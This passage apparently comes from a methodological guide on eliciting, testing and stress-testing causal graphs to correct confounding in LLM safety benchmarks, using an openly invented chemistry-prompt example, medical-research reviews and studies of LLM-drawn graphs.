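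CaPE's weights can take reliability into account. Bonilla and colleagues describe questioning a single expert, but the same calculation could use answers from several experts with different error rates. It assumes that their mistakes are independent given the true graph. In the example above, if three experts each say that the request affects the phrasing, the weight of that arrow rises to 99.8%. If all three are repeating a remark from the same project meeting, their answers provide no more evidence than one answer would, and the weight should stay at 89%. Asking the experts separately before they meet would reduce this problem, though it can't remove mistakes they already share.

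Sometimes experts can't agree on one graph. Rodrigues and colleagues then recommend keeping several and checking whether the result changes from one to another.

### An invented chemistry benchmark

The following example, including its experts and numbers, is invented, because no published study seems to have used an expert-drawn graph to correct an LLM safety benchmark. It follows the four phases of the workshop on online consultations and then estimates an effect, whereas Rodrigues and colleagues stopped at the adjustment set.

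A benchmark has 1,000 chemistry prompts, half from red-teamers with chemistry degrees and half from a homework forum. The team notices that prompts with technical language are labelled harmful much more often, and invites two chemists, two dataset builders and three annotators to a workshop.

In the brainstorming phase, the facilitator asks what "technical language" means. One chemist says it could mean units, jargon or the names of substances, each of which might have a different effect. The group decides to define it by whether a prompt uses a substance's chemical name, such as "sodium hypochlorite", or its everyday name, "bleach". They choose the harm label as the outcome and leave the model's responses for later.

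The facilitator then asks why a prompt would contain a chemical name. The dataset builders say the red-teamers wrote that way out of habit. The chemists add that people rarely use chemical names for household products but often use them for toxic substances. This makes the type of substance a possible confounder, because it may also affect the label.

For the refinement phase, the group has six variables: source, type of substance, aim (whether the writer asks how to make something, use it or understand it), labelling guideline, chemical name and harm label. The facilitator connects all 15 pairs and asks which arrows can go. The group removes five:

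- The annotators never saw where a prompt came from, so source has no direct effect on the label.
- The builders used a stricter guideline for the red-team prompts, which they labelled first. The choice depended only on the source, so the guideline has no direct connection to the substance, the aim or the chemical name.
- The chemists think that people use the same name for a substance whatever they want to do with it, so there is no arrow between aim and chemical name.

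The remaining ten arrows are:

```
source         -->  substance, aim, guideline, chemical name
substance      -->  aim, chemical name, harm label
aim            -->  harm label
guideline      -->  harm label
chemical name  -->  harm label
```

The annotators supply the last arrow. They admit they were more cautious about substances they didn't recognise. That caution is a mediator, but the graph can leave it out because the team wants to estimate the total effect of a substance's name.

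In the exposition phase, the research team presents a graph based on published studies. The graph includes the source, as in the work on probes, and annotators' attitudes, as in the work on dialect. The builders explain that they assigned annotators at random within each batch, so attitudes affect the label but not the chemical name, and adjusting for them is optional. The published studies don't cover types of substance, so the team would have missed that confounder without the chemists.

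To reconcile the graphs, the team applies the backdoor criterion to the combined graph. Every backdoor path from the chemical name begins with an arrow from either source or substance, so adjusting for these two variables blocks them all. The team doesn't need to adjust for the guideline because it depends only on the source. The team rejects a suggestion to add a column recording whether a model refused the prompt, because both the name and the aim could affect refusal, which makes refusal a collider.

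The table shows how many prompts each group contains and what share of them have a harmful label.

| Source | Substance | With chemical name | With everyday name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Toxic | 240 prompts, 90% harmful | 60 prompts, 80% harmful |
| Red team | Household | 100 prompts, 50% harmful | 100 prompts, 40% harmful |
| Forum | Toxic | 60 prompts, 40% harmful | 40 prompts, 30% harmful |
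| Forum | Household | 80 prompts, 20% harmful | 320 prompts, 10% harmful |

About 64% of prompts with a chemical name are labelled harmful, compared with 25% of other prompts, a gap of 38 percentage points. Adjusting for source alone reduces the gap to 20 points. Also adjusting for substance, based on what the chemists knew about names, halves it to 10.

If the graph is right, the last 10 points are a real effect of the chemical name on the annotators. The chemists can confirm that bleach is no more dangerous under its chemical name, so a guard model should not learn this effect. To reduce it, the team could give annotators a glossary and have them relabel the prompts. Relabeling would not remove the other 28 points, which come from the mix of prompts. To reduce those, the team could rewrite some prompts so that chemical names are equally common in all four groups.

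When the team circulates the final graph, one of the chemists reconsiders whether it needs an arrow from aim to chemical name, because someone who plans to make a substance may have looked it up and copied its chemical name. If the arrow belongs there, adjusting for source and substance is no longer enough, because the path chemical name ← aim → harm label is open. Adjusting for aim as well works under both versions of the graph, so the team can do that without settling the argument. It then has to classify 1,000 prompts by aim and divide them into three times as many groups.

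The other chemist replies that the arrow may run the opposite way, because the choice of name can change what the writer is asking for. A chemical name can specify a pure substance where the everyday name means a diluted product. Aim would then be a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect. No single adjustment set is right under all three graphs, so the team would have to report the estimate with and without adjusting for aim, or ask the red-teamers how they chose their words.

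## Why elicited graphs can be wrong

The two chemists in the invented workshop knew that they disagreed about an arrow, so the team could report its estimate under both versions of the graph. When everyone in a workshop shares a mistake, nobody disagrees, so the team doesn't know to check an alternative. The harm depends on how the mistake changes the adjustment set. Some wrong arrows leave the estimate unchanged, while others make a real effect look like zero.

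### What each kind of error does to an estimate

If nobody at the workshop had thought of the type of substance, the team would have adjusted only for source and reported that a chemical name raises the harm rate in the chemistry benchmark by 20 percentage points. The true effect is 10. A larger benchmark wouldn't help, because a million prompts collected in the same way would only give a more precise estimate of 20. *DoWhy* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a free software library for causal inference, points out that confidence intervals assume the graph is right and so overstate how certain the answer is.

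The team would also have reported 20 points if it had listed the type of substance but left out the arrow from substance to chemical name, because adjusting for source would then have seemed to be enough under the backdoor criterion. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another (Kasza, 2016, *Vetting the Expert*), so the chemistry group made five such claims when it removed five arrows.

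An unnecessary arrow usually does less harm. Suppose somebody says that the day of the week affects both how people write and how annotators label, when it affects neither. Adjusting for the day would divide the four groups of prompts into 28. The estimate would still average about 10 points, but it would be less precise, because each day would have only five or six of the forum's 40 toxic prompts with everyday names. A few of the 28 groups might contain only one kind of name, and positivity would then fail.

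Unnecessary arrows can still cause problems. Sharma and colleagues simulate an analyst who mistakes a variable that affects only the treatment for a confounder and adjusts for it. The resulting estimates vary widely from one sample to the next. The remedy is to stop adjusting for that variable, but the analyst might instead blame the statistical method or collect more data. Unnecessary arrows can also make a collider look like a confounder, as with the forum in the earlier example. If nobody recorded the supposed common cause, the team may wrongly conclude that it can't estimate the effect.

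Experts often draw an unnecessary arrow because they mistake an indirect effect for a direct one. *Causal Order* (2023) proves that even a perfect expert's answers can produce a graph with wrong arrows, although the graph still orders the variables correctly from causes to effects. If the graph and the data include every common cause, adjusting for everything before the feature in that order satisfies the backdoor criterion, even if some arrows are wrong. The forum example doesn't meet that condition because the team has no record of the writers' habits or the topic.

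A reversed arrow can do more damage. In another simulation by Sharma and colleagues, a treatment raises the chance that a mediator is present from 5% to 95%, and the mediator adds 10 to the outcome. The total effect is therefore 9 (the paper's text gives 10). An analyst who reverses the arrow between treatment and mediator will adjust for the mediator and find an effect of zero, with a narrow confidence interval. The data fit both graphs equally well, so only outside knowledge or an experiment could expose the mistake.

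Other reversals do no harm. If the chemistry team had reversed the arrow between source and type of substance, it would still have adjusted for both.

A graph can be wrong even when its arrows are correct, if a variable is too vague. Suppose a team is studying rude wording and adds a "toxicity" node, measured by a classifier's score. The score rises both when a request is dangerous and when its wording is rude. Danger may be a confounder, but rudeness is the feature the team is studying. Adjusting for the score would remove part of the effect of rudeness, and not adjusting for it would leave any confounding by danger in place. The team needs a separate measure of danger, perhaps ratings from specialists who read a neutrally worded summary of each request.

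Researchers can also overlook an arrow created by how they define their variables. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* began with a graph in which no feature of a clinical trial's design affected any other. But the researchers had counted every trial without a control group as neither randomised nor blinded, so having a control group affected the other two features by definition. They later judged their original assumption likely false and revised the graph after comparing it with the data. A benchmark team that records every empty response as a refusal would create a similar arrow, from response length to refusal.

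Those researchers had published their first graph in advance and reported the analyses with revised graphs as exploratory, so readers can tell which graph came first. Without such a record, a team can choose whichever graph gives the answer it wants. In the chemistry benchmark, each variable added to the adjustment set made the gap smaller. A team that wanted to show that its annotators ignored wording could keep adding variables until the gap was small, then draw a graph to justify the final set, and readers could not tell that the graph was drawn after the analysis.

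### Evidence from medical research

It's hard to say how often experts make these mistakes, because researchers seldom know the true graph. Sharma and colleagues report that, in their experience with DoWhy users, getting a graph from domain experts is often difficult. Experts struggle to decide which variables to include and at what level of detail. Sometimes they confuse correlation with causation, and sometimes nobody understands the system well enough. The paper doesn't count how many experts had each problem.

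Reviews of published graphs show how well researchers justify their graphs and whether they follow them, though these reviews can't measure errors directly either. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray and colleagues, 2020) examined 234 health research articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using causal graphs. Only 144 made a graph available. Eight of those (6%) cited a source for any arrow, and no article reported checking its graph against the data. In 25 graphs (17%), at least one node combined several variables, as "toxicity" does.

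The median graph in that review had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables allow 66 arrows, so a graph of that size omits 37, and each omission is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. Only four of the 144 graphs included every possible arrow. Researchers stated which causal effect they wanted to estimate, such as a total or a direct effect, in only 48 of the 234 articles (21%), although the right adjustment set depends on that choice.

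A more recent review, *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026), examined 72 graphs from 66 studies in four of the most prestigious medical journals. For 50 of the graphs (about 70%), the researchers who drew them didn't specify any evidence for the arrows. For another 11 they cited published evidence, and for the remaining 11 they claimed to have evidence but gave no citation. They reported that experts had contributed to only 11 of the 72 graphs. When no evidence is cited, a reader who doubts an arrow can't find out why it is there. The arrow may still be correct, and some arrows, such as one from age to heart disease, need no support.

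For 39 of the 72 graphs (54%), the researchers' analysis didn't match their graph. Of the 67 graphs used to identify confounders, 19 had an analysis that left some of those confounders out, in 15 cases mainly because of missing data. A benchmark team that has lost its source records would have the same problem. In 23 cases, the researchers adjusted for variables that weren't confounders in their graph. These variables were in the graph in 16 cases and not in the other seven.

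The 54% is a rate of inconsistency, and the rate of wrong answers could be much lower. For instance, adjusting for a variable that affects only the outcome does no harm. Deng and Du didn't examine how the departures affected the estimates. But they excluded studies that didn't make their graph available, and those studies may have been less careful.

Researchers reported drawing the graph at the design stage in only 26 of the 72 cases. The rest may have done so without mentioning it, but readers can't rule out that the results influenced those graphs. Only three graphs (4%) showed a collider. Some of the studies may have had no relevant colliders, but researchers can't use a graph to avoid adjusting for a collider it leaves out.

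Building a graph from earlier studies doesn't avoid these problems. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, a review of guidance on the subject, warns that earlier researchers may have chosen their control variables without causal reasoning. It also found little information on how to consult experts.

### Several graphs for the same question

People who draw graphs for the same question can disagree widely. In Rodrigues and colleagues' study of online consultations, the experts and the research team agreed on only seven of the 15 confounders. The researchers didn't estimate the effect, so nobody knows whether the two lists would have led to different estimates.

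*Building causal models in pain research* uses the same four phases but keeps the sources of knowledge apart for longer. It builds three graphs about executive functioning (mental skills such as planning) and changes in people's pain: one from published studies, one from researchers, and one from people who live with chronic pain. In each workshop, participants give their views separately before the group looks for a consensus. This makes it easier to see who disagrees about what before the graphs are combined.

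To find out whether the choice of graph affects the answer, a researcher needs a question with a known answer. *Synthesizing Subject-matter Expertise for Variable Selection in Causal Effect Estimation* (Debertin, Jurado Vélez and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the Coronary Drug Project, an old clinical trial, to examine whether patients given a placebo reduced their risk of death by taking it regularly. An inert pill should make almost no difference, but patients who take their pills reliably may differ from the others in many ways that affect survival.

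Debertin and colleagues built graphs using several approaches and derived adjustment sets from each. When they used only information from the start of the trial, all the sets gave similar, biased estimates. When they also adjusted for factors that changed during the trial, the graph that focused on causes and predictors of death gave the best result.

Agreement between graphs is weak evidence that any of them is right. If three experts' graphs of a benchmark all give an effect of 10 points, the experts may still have missed the same confounder. Debertin and colleagues recommend starting with everything that predicts the outcome, which for a benchmark means asking what affects the harm label before asking what affects the phrasing.

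Sometimes two graphs differ only because one expert knows more about part of the problem. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) uses the example of an aid agency that consults two experts about famine. They agree that rainfall affects crop yields but draw different graphs. The paper gives conditions under which such models are compatible. One expert may include causes of a variable that the other leaves out, but the two must agree on how the variables they share affect it. The chemists' graphs fail this test because their arrows between aim and chemical name point in opposite directions.

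Digitale (2021), like Rodrigues and colleagues, recommends running the analysis under each plausible graph. This works for two or three graphs, but if a team is unsure whether each of ten arrows exists, there are up to 1,024. The team could sample from them, but *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) reports that researchers have done little work on choosing an adjustment set when the graph is uncertain.

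### How safety benchmarks differ from medical studies

No published study seems to have measured how often experts draw incorrect causal graphs of safety data, so the best available evidence comes from medicine. A missing or reversed arrow has the same effects in any field. Benchmark researchers have less practice and fewer reporting standards than medical researchers, so they probably wouldn't document their graphs any better.

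Benchmark teams have an easier task than doctors in one respect, because many arrows in a benchmark's graph describe decisions that the team made itself. If somebody kept the records, the team can look up which annotators labelled which prompts, whereas a doctor can't look up whether diet affects a disease.

However, the people with these records may not be in the workshop. *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* describes a large project to draw graphs of how the disease develops. Most of its experts worked in Australia, which had very few cases, so many had little direct experience of treating COVID-19. They could still contribute what they knew about infections and the lungs. Likewise, a chemist may draw reliable arrows between substances and danger while only guessing at those between prompts and labels.

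Contested definitions of harm are a bigger problem. Safety experts can disagree about the outcome itself, whereas doctors may disagree about what killed a patient but rarely about whether the patient is dead. Suppose one drug specialist labels all advice on testing street drugs harmless because it prevents overdoses, and another labels it harmful because it helps people take drugs. Changing "tap water" to "ecstasy" in a question about testing kits would change the second specialist's label but not the first's. Only the second specialist's graph would then need an arrow from the substance's name to the label.

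Both graphs would be correct, because they describe different variables. A facilitator who treated this as a disagreement about causes might keep the arrow to be safe and estimate its strength from a mixture of both specialists' labels. The estimate would be too high for one policy and too low for the other. The graph should have a separate node for the label under each policy.

Attackers also respond to the systems that safety researchers build. If a guard model flags requests that contain "without getting caught", people who want to evade it will drop the phrase. The guard model then affects the phrasing of later prompts, and an arrow that an expert drew correctly last year may be wrong for this year's attacks. The graph can show this without a cycle if it has separate nodes for phrasing before and after the guard model's release. A finished benchmark's prompts and labels stay the same,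 so its graph doesn't go out of date in this way, but the graph may not describe the prompts people are sending now.

### Graphs written by language models

Asking an LLM for a graph is much cheaper than holding a workshop. In *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed*, Aziz and Brookhart (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 for graphs for the question of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, prevent cardiovascular disease. They used four styles of prompt with GPT-4o and one with o1, three times each, and compared the 15 graphs with the seven items in a standard formula for predicting the disease.

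All 15 graphs left out race, and only seven included all six of the other items. The formula is for prediction, so an item missing from a graph isn't always a missing confounder. But six graphs also left out cholesterol, which is hard to defend. Doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, and high cholesterol leads to heart disease, so cholesterol is one of the most obvious confounders in the study.

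Another graph had a two-way arrow between statins and cholesterol, which makes a cycle. Cholesterol before treatment affects who gets statins, and statins affect cholesterol afterwards, so the graph needed separate nodes for cholesterol before and after treatment. The models' references were unreliable too. In the three runs where GPT-4o had seen one example graph, it cited 31 sources, six of which did not exist. Both models are now old, and the study covers only one very well-researched question. Newer models may do better on that question, but a less familiar one would be harder.

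A later paper, *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite error, too many arrows. It tested six models on Asia, a published network of eight variables about lung disease. Most found the true arrows more reliably than they avoided false ones. For example, several drew an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness, although in the network smoking causes breathlessness only through disease. GPT-5.2 scored nearly perfectly and was more likely to abstain when unsure.

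The results also depended on how much the researchers told the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 when it saw only the variable names and 0.84 when it saw detailed descriptions. The most detailed descriptions included causal hints that revealed part of the graph, so some of that improvement reflects reading comprehension.

A high score on Asia is weak evidence of causal knowledge, because a model may remember the graph. *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) tested this by giving models the name of a published source and asking them to list the variables in its graph. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B both did this for a slightly shortened version of Asia and for a five-variable network about lung cancer. They also reproduced all four arrows of the cancer network.

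Memorization seems to reduce errors substantially on small graphs. GPT-4o made 0.06 errors per true arrow on the two graphs it had memorized, compared with 0.80 on other graphs of up to ten variables. Two graphs are a small sample, and they may also be easier than the others. On a 37-variable medical network, GPT-4o had memorized most of the variables but not the arrows, and it did worse than on other graphs of similar size. GPT-5.2 wasn't part of that study, but it may have memorized Asia, which has been in print since 1988, so its score on that graph is weak evidence of how it would do on an unpublished one.

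Babakov and colleagues also compared ways of asking. The table shows GPT-4o's errors on graphs of up to ten variables, per true arrow.

| Way of asking | False arrows | Missed arrows |
|---|---|---|
| One question for each pair of variables | 1.49 | 0.18 |
| One question for each set of three | 2.04 | 0.10 |
| One question for the whole graph | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Three simulated experts, majority vote | 0.44 | 0.36 |

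Babakov and colleagues conclude that asking for the whole graph at once works best because it leads to the fewest total errors. That total counts a false arrow the same as a missed one. A team looking for confounders may prefer to ask about pairs of variables, which missed fewer than half as many arrows, and have people delete the false arrows. The team couldn't use the unedited graph, though, because it would contain almost two false arrows for every true one and could easily show mediators and colliders as confounders.

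*CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of an LLM's mistakes by using its opinion only where three algorithms that infer causal graphs from data disagree. When all three agree about a pair of variables, the method accepts their result. On a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of pairs and were right about 99.6% of those, though most were probably pairs with no arrow. For the remaining pairs, the method weighs the algorithms' votes against the LLM's opinion, based on how well the LLM does on 30 pairs where the algorithms agree. The final graph had 28 errors, compared with 69 for the next-best method that used an LLM.

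A benchmark team could borrow the idea of testing the LLM first. The team could ask about arrows that its records already settle, and ignore the LLM if it gets those wrong. Passing the test would be only weak evidence that the LLM is right about the doubtful arrows, because they are likely to be harder. Peng and colleagues' method assumes that the LLM is equally reliable on settled and doubtful arrows.

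Aziz and Brookhart suggest using LLMs for brainstorming, with experts checking the results. That seems reasonable for benchmarks too, as long as the team remembers that an LLM has no access to undocumented facts about the benchmark. For the chemistry benchmark, an LLM might well generate the hypothesis that people tend to use chemical names for toxic substances. But it would have no information about the stricter labelling guideline for the red-team prompts unless somebody had written that down.

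## Testing a graph against data and allowing for missing confounders

A team can check part of a causal graph against data, whether the graph came from an expert or an LLM. Each missing arrow implies that two variables are unrelated once certain others are held fixed, and the team can test this on the benchmark's prompts. The test can expose some wrong graphs, but passing it doesn't confirm that a graph is right, because graphs that imply different effects can fit the same data equally well. The test can also miss a confounder that nobody recorded, so a team can calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to change its conclusion.

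### What a graph implies about the data

Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among prompts that have the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. A graph implies that two variables are conditionally independent whenever the variables held fixed block every path between them.

In the invented benchmark of 1,000 red-team and ordinary prompts, the simplest graph is the fork phrasing ← source → harm label. Holding the source fixed blocks the only path between phrasing and label, so they should be independent within each source. The data fit the graph, since 90% of red-team prompts and 10% of ordinary prompts are labeled harmful in either phrasing.

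Real percentages would not match this exactly. With 400 how-to prompts and 100 others in the red-team set, a difference of up to about 7 percentage points could easily be due to chance, so a team could miss a small effect of phrasing.

*Robust causal inference using Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Textor, van der Zander and colleagues, 2017) presents a version of the dagitty software that lists the independences a graph implies and tests them all. In its sports medicine example, the graph lacks an arrow from a team's motivation to its warm-up exercises. The graph implies 64 testable independences, so a 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms even if the graph were right. After a correction for the number of tests, three independences still failed, and all three concerned motivation and warm-up exercises.

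A test can fail because an arrow is missing, but Textor and colleagues also list reversed arrows, unrecorded common causes and measurement error as possible reasons. If a classifier guessed each prompt's source and got 20% wrong, as in the earlier example, those errors alone would make the fork fail the test even though it is correct. The team should check the source records before adding an arrow from phrasing to label.

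Some of a graph's implications can't fail a test even if they are false. In the invented chemistry workshop, the team removed five arrows from its graph, which gives five independences to test. Four of them involve the source or the labelling guideline, but the team used one guideline for all the red-team prompts and another for all the forum prompts. The guideline therefore never varies within a source, so it can't correlate with anything there. The source never varies within a guideline either, so the data can't test whether a prompt's source affected the annotators.

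The remaining useful test checks the assumption that a writer's aim has no link to the choice between a chemical name and an everyday one. One of the chemists came to doubt this assumption after the workshop. If it holds, then among prompts from the same source about the same type of substance, writers who want to make the substance should use chemical names as often as writers who want to understand it. The team could run this test by classifying a sample of prompts by aim.

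### Different graphs that fit the same data

Passing a test is weak support for a graph because other graphs may imply the same independences. Verma and Pearl (1990) show in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same uncoupled colliders. A collider is uncoupled if no arrow joins its two causes.

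By this rule, the fork is equivalent to the chain phrasing → source → harm label, because both link the source to the other two variables and neither has a collider. The table shows five graphs applied to the same 1,000 prompts.

| Graph | Implied independence | Do the data fit? | Effect of how-to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrasing ← source → label | Phrasing and label, within each source | Yes | 0 points |
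| phrasing → source → label | Phrasing and label, within each source | Yes | 48 points |
| phrasing ← source ← label | Phrasing and label, within each source | Yes | 0 points |
| phrasing → source ← label | Phrasing and label, over all prompts | No | 0 points |
| phrasing → label (source left out) | None | Can't be tested | 48 points |

The chain in the second row would be correct if "source" were a folder. Suppose a program sorts one pool of prompts into two folders, mostly by phrasing, and a strict team labels one folder while a lenient team labels the other. Changing a prompt's phrasing would often change its folder and its label. There is no backdoor path, so the whole raw gap of 48 percentage points is an effect of phrasing. Adjusting for the folder would wrongly remove that effect.

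A larger benchmark collected in the same way would fit the fork and this chain equally well. To choose between them, the team has to know how it collected the prompts. If the source was fixed before anyone chose the phrasing, the second row is impossible, and the effect is zero under both of the remaining graphs that fit. The team then doesn't need to know whether the source affected the label or whether, as in the third row, the team first decided how many harmful prompts it wanted and assigned most of them to red-teamers.

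The last row is the most dangerous because no data on phrasing and labels could show that it is wrong. Textor and colleagues point out that a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables has no testable implications. If a team forgets the source and draws a single arrow from phrasing to label, its graph will pass every test, but its estimate will be wrong by 48 points.

On larger graphs, the ambiguity sometimes doesn't matter. Textor and colleagues examined a published graph about bilirubin, a substance in the blood, and high blood pressure. It had 41 arrows and was one of 40 equivalent graphs. Thirty of the arrows had the same direction in all 40 graphs, and the other 11 varied. One adjustment set was valid for the effect of bilirubin on blood pressure in all 40. But only 51 of the 136 cause-and-outcome pairs that could be studied with that graph had such a set, so a team has to check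 whether one exists for its own question.

The two chemists' disagreement is harder to resolve. Data could show a link between aim and chemical name, but the graphs with the arrow from aim to name and from name to aim are equivalent, so we can't tell from the prompts whether to adjust for aim.

### Comparing a graph with shuffled versions of itself

On a large graph, some implied independences will fail even if the graph is broadly right, and it is hard to say how many failures are too many. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of tests that the accepted graphs failed on three real datasets: 8% for proteins in human cells, 50% for the fuel consumption of cars, and 22% for delays in a cloud computing system. A team that required a failure rate of 5% or less would have rejected all three graphs.

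Eulig and colleagues therefore compare a graph with random versions of itself. They keep the arrows in place but shuffle the variable names, so that "source" might end up where "label" was. Every shuffled graph implies the same number of independences as the original. The *p*-value is the share of shuffled graphs that fail no more tests than the original. If the *p*-value is above a threshold such as 5%, the graph is no better than chance and counts as falsified. If it is below the threshold, the graph is, in their words, "corroborated (but not verified)".

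Before running the test, they count how many shuffled versions of the graph are equivalent to the original, to check whether the test could falsify the graph. The fork fails this check. Three names can be arranged in six ways, and two of them leave the source in the middle, which gives an equivalent graph. A third of the shuffled graphs will always do as well as the original, so the *p*-value can't fall below 33% and the test can't be used to evaluate the fork.

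The chemistry graph would pass the check easily, because only two of the 720 arrangements of its six variables are equivalent to it. But a good result would mean little, because four of the graph's five independences are certain to hold given how the team assigned the guidelines. Many shuffled graphs would fail on the same data, so the chemistry graph would do better than them by including facts that the team had already looked up.

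Eulig and colleagues tested how much error the test can detect by simulating experts who knew the true arrows among some of the variables and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, the test rejected the graphs of experts who knew 80% of the variables or fewer. It also rejected graphs with at least one error for every two true arrows, which is about ten errors on the protein network, with its 19 arrows. The test is therefore useful for rejecting a graph with many errors. But a single reversed arrow can make a mediator look like a confounder, so passing the test is poor evidence that a particular adjustment set is valid.

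### Looking for contradictions between answers

Another approach is to look for contradictions between several answers from the same source. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) do this in *Self-Compatibility* for algorithms that infer causal graphs from data. They run an algorithm on all the variables and again on smaller subsets, then check whether the results could all describe one system. If the algorithm infers that phrasing affects length when the data include topic, but that length affects phrasing when they include dialect instead, at least one result is wrong.

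On 100 simulated datasets, algorithms' contradictions correlated with their errors, with a correlation of 0.52 after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph. When Faller and colleagues used the score to choose between two settings of the same algorithm, they picked the more accurate setting for 68% of the datasets and the less accurate one for 28%.

This method tests the algorithm, not a particular graph. An algorithm can produce the right graph from the full data and still produce a conflicting one from a subset. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy either. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that orders the variables by a simple statistical property, draws every possible arrow and adds a hidden common cause for every pair. Its graphs never contradict each other, but they are useless because they leave every effect undetermined.

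Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating bivariate causal statements based on mutual compatibility*, extend the idea to statements about pairs of variables, which could come from people or LLMs. For each pair, somebody says whether one variable affects the other, directly or indirectly, and whether the two have a common cause. A consistent set of answers has to follow three rules:

- The effects can't form a cycle.
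- If A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C.
- If the answers imply a common cause of two variables, the answer for that pair has to include one.

The score is the smallest number of changes that would make the answers follow all three rules. For example, suppose a dataset builder says that the source affects what a prompt requests, that the request affects the label, and that the source doesn't affect the label. One of these answers has to change, unless two effects of the source cancel out exactly. The builder may have meant only that annotators never saw the source, in which case the facilitator can correct the misunderstanding right away.

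In simulations, the score roughly matched the number of random errors that Jahn and Janzing had added, but experts' errors often aren't random. If every chemist forgets that the type of substance affects the choice of name, their answers can be perfectly consistent and still leave out the confounder.

Jahn and Janzing also scored LLMs' estimates of the size of each effect among five variables, including national income, child mortality and life expectancy. Numerical estimates don't contradict each other as long as the variables are in a consistent order, so this score measures plausibility instead. It assumes that a model of all five variables should need less hidden confounding than separate models of each pair, because some of the pairs' common causes will be among the five. A few LLMs scored no better than randomly chosen numbers. Others did well, though a high score doesn't mean that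 the estimates are correct.

### Learning the graph from data

Since a graph implies independences, a team could try to work backwards from the independences in its data to the graph. Verma and Pearl describe how to do this:

1. Link every pair of variables that remains correlated whichever other variables are held fixed.
2. Find each pair of unlinked variables that share a neighbour. If holding the neighbour fixed never makes them independent, the neighbour is a collider, so draw both arrows into it.
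3. Add any arrowheads that are needed to avoid a cycle or a further collider.

The procedure assumes that no independence in the data is a coincidence, such as two effects cancelling out. On the 1,000 prompts, it links phrasing to source and source to label. It leaves phrasing and label unlinked because they are independent within each source. The source isn't a collider, so the procedure draws no arrowheads and returns

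```
phrasing  ---  source  ---  harm label
```

This is a correct summary of the data, but it is compatible with an effect of zero and an effect of 48 points.

Newer algorithms can sometimes orient more arrows by making further assumptions, for instance about the shape of the random variation in each variable. The resulting graph depends heavily on the choice of algorithm. In *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied three algorithms to the same prompt features and response types and obtained graphs with 174, 213 and 381 arrows.

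Simulations with a known graph don't show that any one algorithm is best. *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI* (2026) tested five algorithms on artificial brain-imaging data. On a fork, NOTEARS made one error, while the older algorithms PC and GES made nine each, and about 82% of the arrows they drew were false. But on a collider, only PC and GES found both true arrows. Eulig and colleagues found that NOTEARS's graph of the real protein data was no better than a shuffled one.

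According to *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, these algorithms can also return implausible arrows because they don't distinguish variables that come from outside the system from those it produces, so researchers have to exclude such arrows themselves. For a benchmark, that could mean ruling out any arrow from an annotator's label to the wording of a prompt that already existed. A learned graph can suggest useful questions for the people who built the benchmark. If it links two variables that the experts left unlinked, the facilitator should ask why.

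### How strong a missing confounder would have to be

None of these methods can rule out a common cause that nobody recorded. A sensitivity analysis, like Kireyev's for refusals in chat logs, calculates how strong such a cause would have to be to explain the result.

Suppose the team had lost its source records and knew only that 74% of the how-to prompts and 26% of the others have a harmful label. The risk ratio, which is one share divided by the other, is 2.85. Let *a* be how many times more common a hidden confounder is among the how-to prompts than among the others, and let *b* be how many times it multiplies the share of harmful labels. If phrasing has no effect, the confounder can't produce a risk ratio larger than the bias factor:

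```
bias factor = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)
```

The ratio is largest when every how-to prompt has the confounder, so a share 1/*a* of the others have it. If the harm rate without the confounder is *h*, the how-to prompts have a harm rate of *bh* and the others have a rate of *h*(1 + (*b* − 1)/*a*). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the formula.

The E-value, a common summary in epidemiology, is the strength the confounder would need if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting the bias factor equal to the observed risk ratio *RR* and solving gives

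```
E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2.85 + √(2.85 × 1.85) ≈ 5.1
```

A hidden confounder could explain the whole association if it were 5.1 times as common among how-to prompts as among other prompts and multiplied the harm rate by 5.1.

The source of the prompts was such a confounder. The red team supplied 80% of the how-to prompts and 20% of the others, so *a* is 4, and the harm rates of 90% and 10% make *b* equal to 9. The bias factor is therefore 36/12, or 3.0, which is more than the observed risk ratio of 2.85. A team that compared only the 4 with the E-value would have wrongly ruled out the source. One of the two ratios can be below the E-value if the other is high enough, but neither can be below the risk ratio.

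An E-value of 5.1 offers little reassurance when a benchmark combines several collections. If all the prompts from one collection are labelled harmful and all those from another harmless, *b* is infinite and the bias factor equals *a*. The source alone could then explain any difference in phrasing between the two collections.

It takes less confounding to explain a smaller effect. In the chemistry benchmark, after adjustment for source and type of substance, harm rates were 49% with a chemical name and 39% without one, a risk ratio of 1.26.

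| Strength of the missing confounder (*a* and *b*) | Bias factor | Enough to explain 2.85? | Enough to explain 1.26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.13 | No | No |
| 2 and 2 | 1.33 | No | Yes |
| 4 and 4 | 2.29 | No | Yes |
| 4 and 9 | 3.00 | Yes | Yes |

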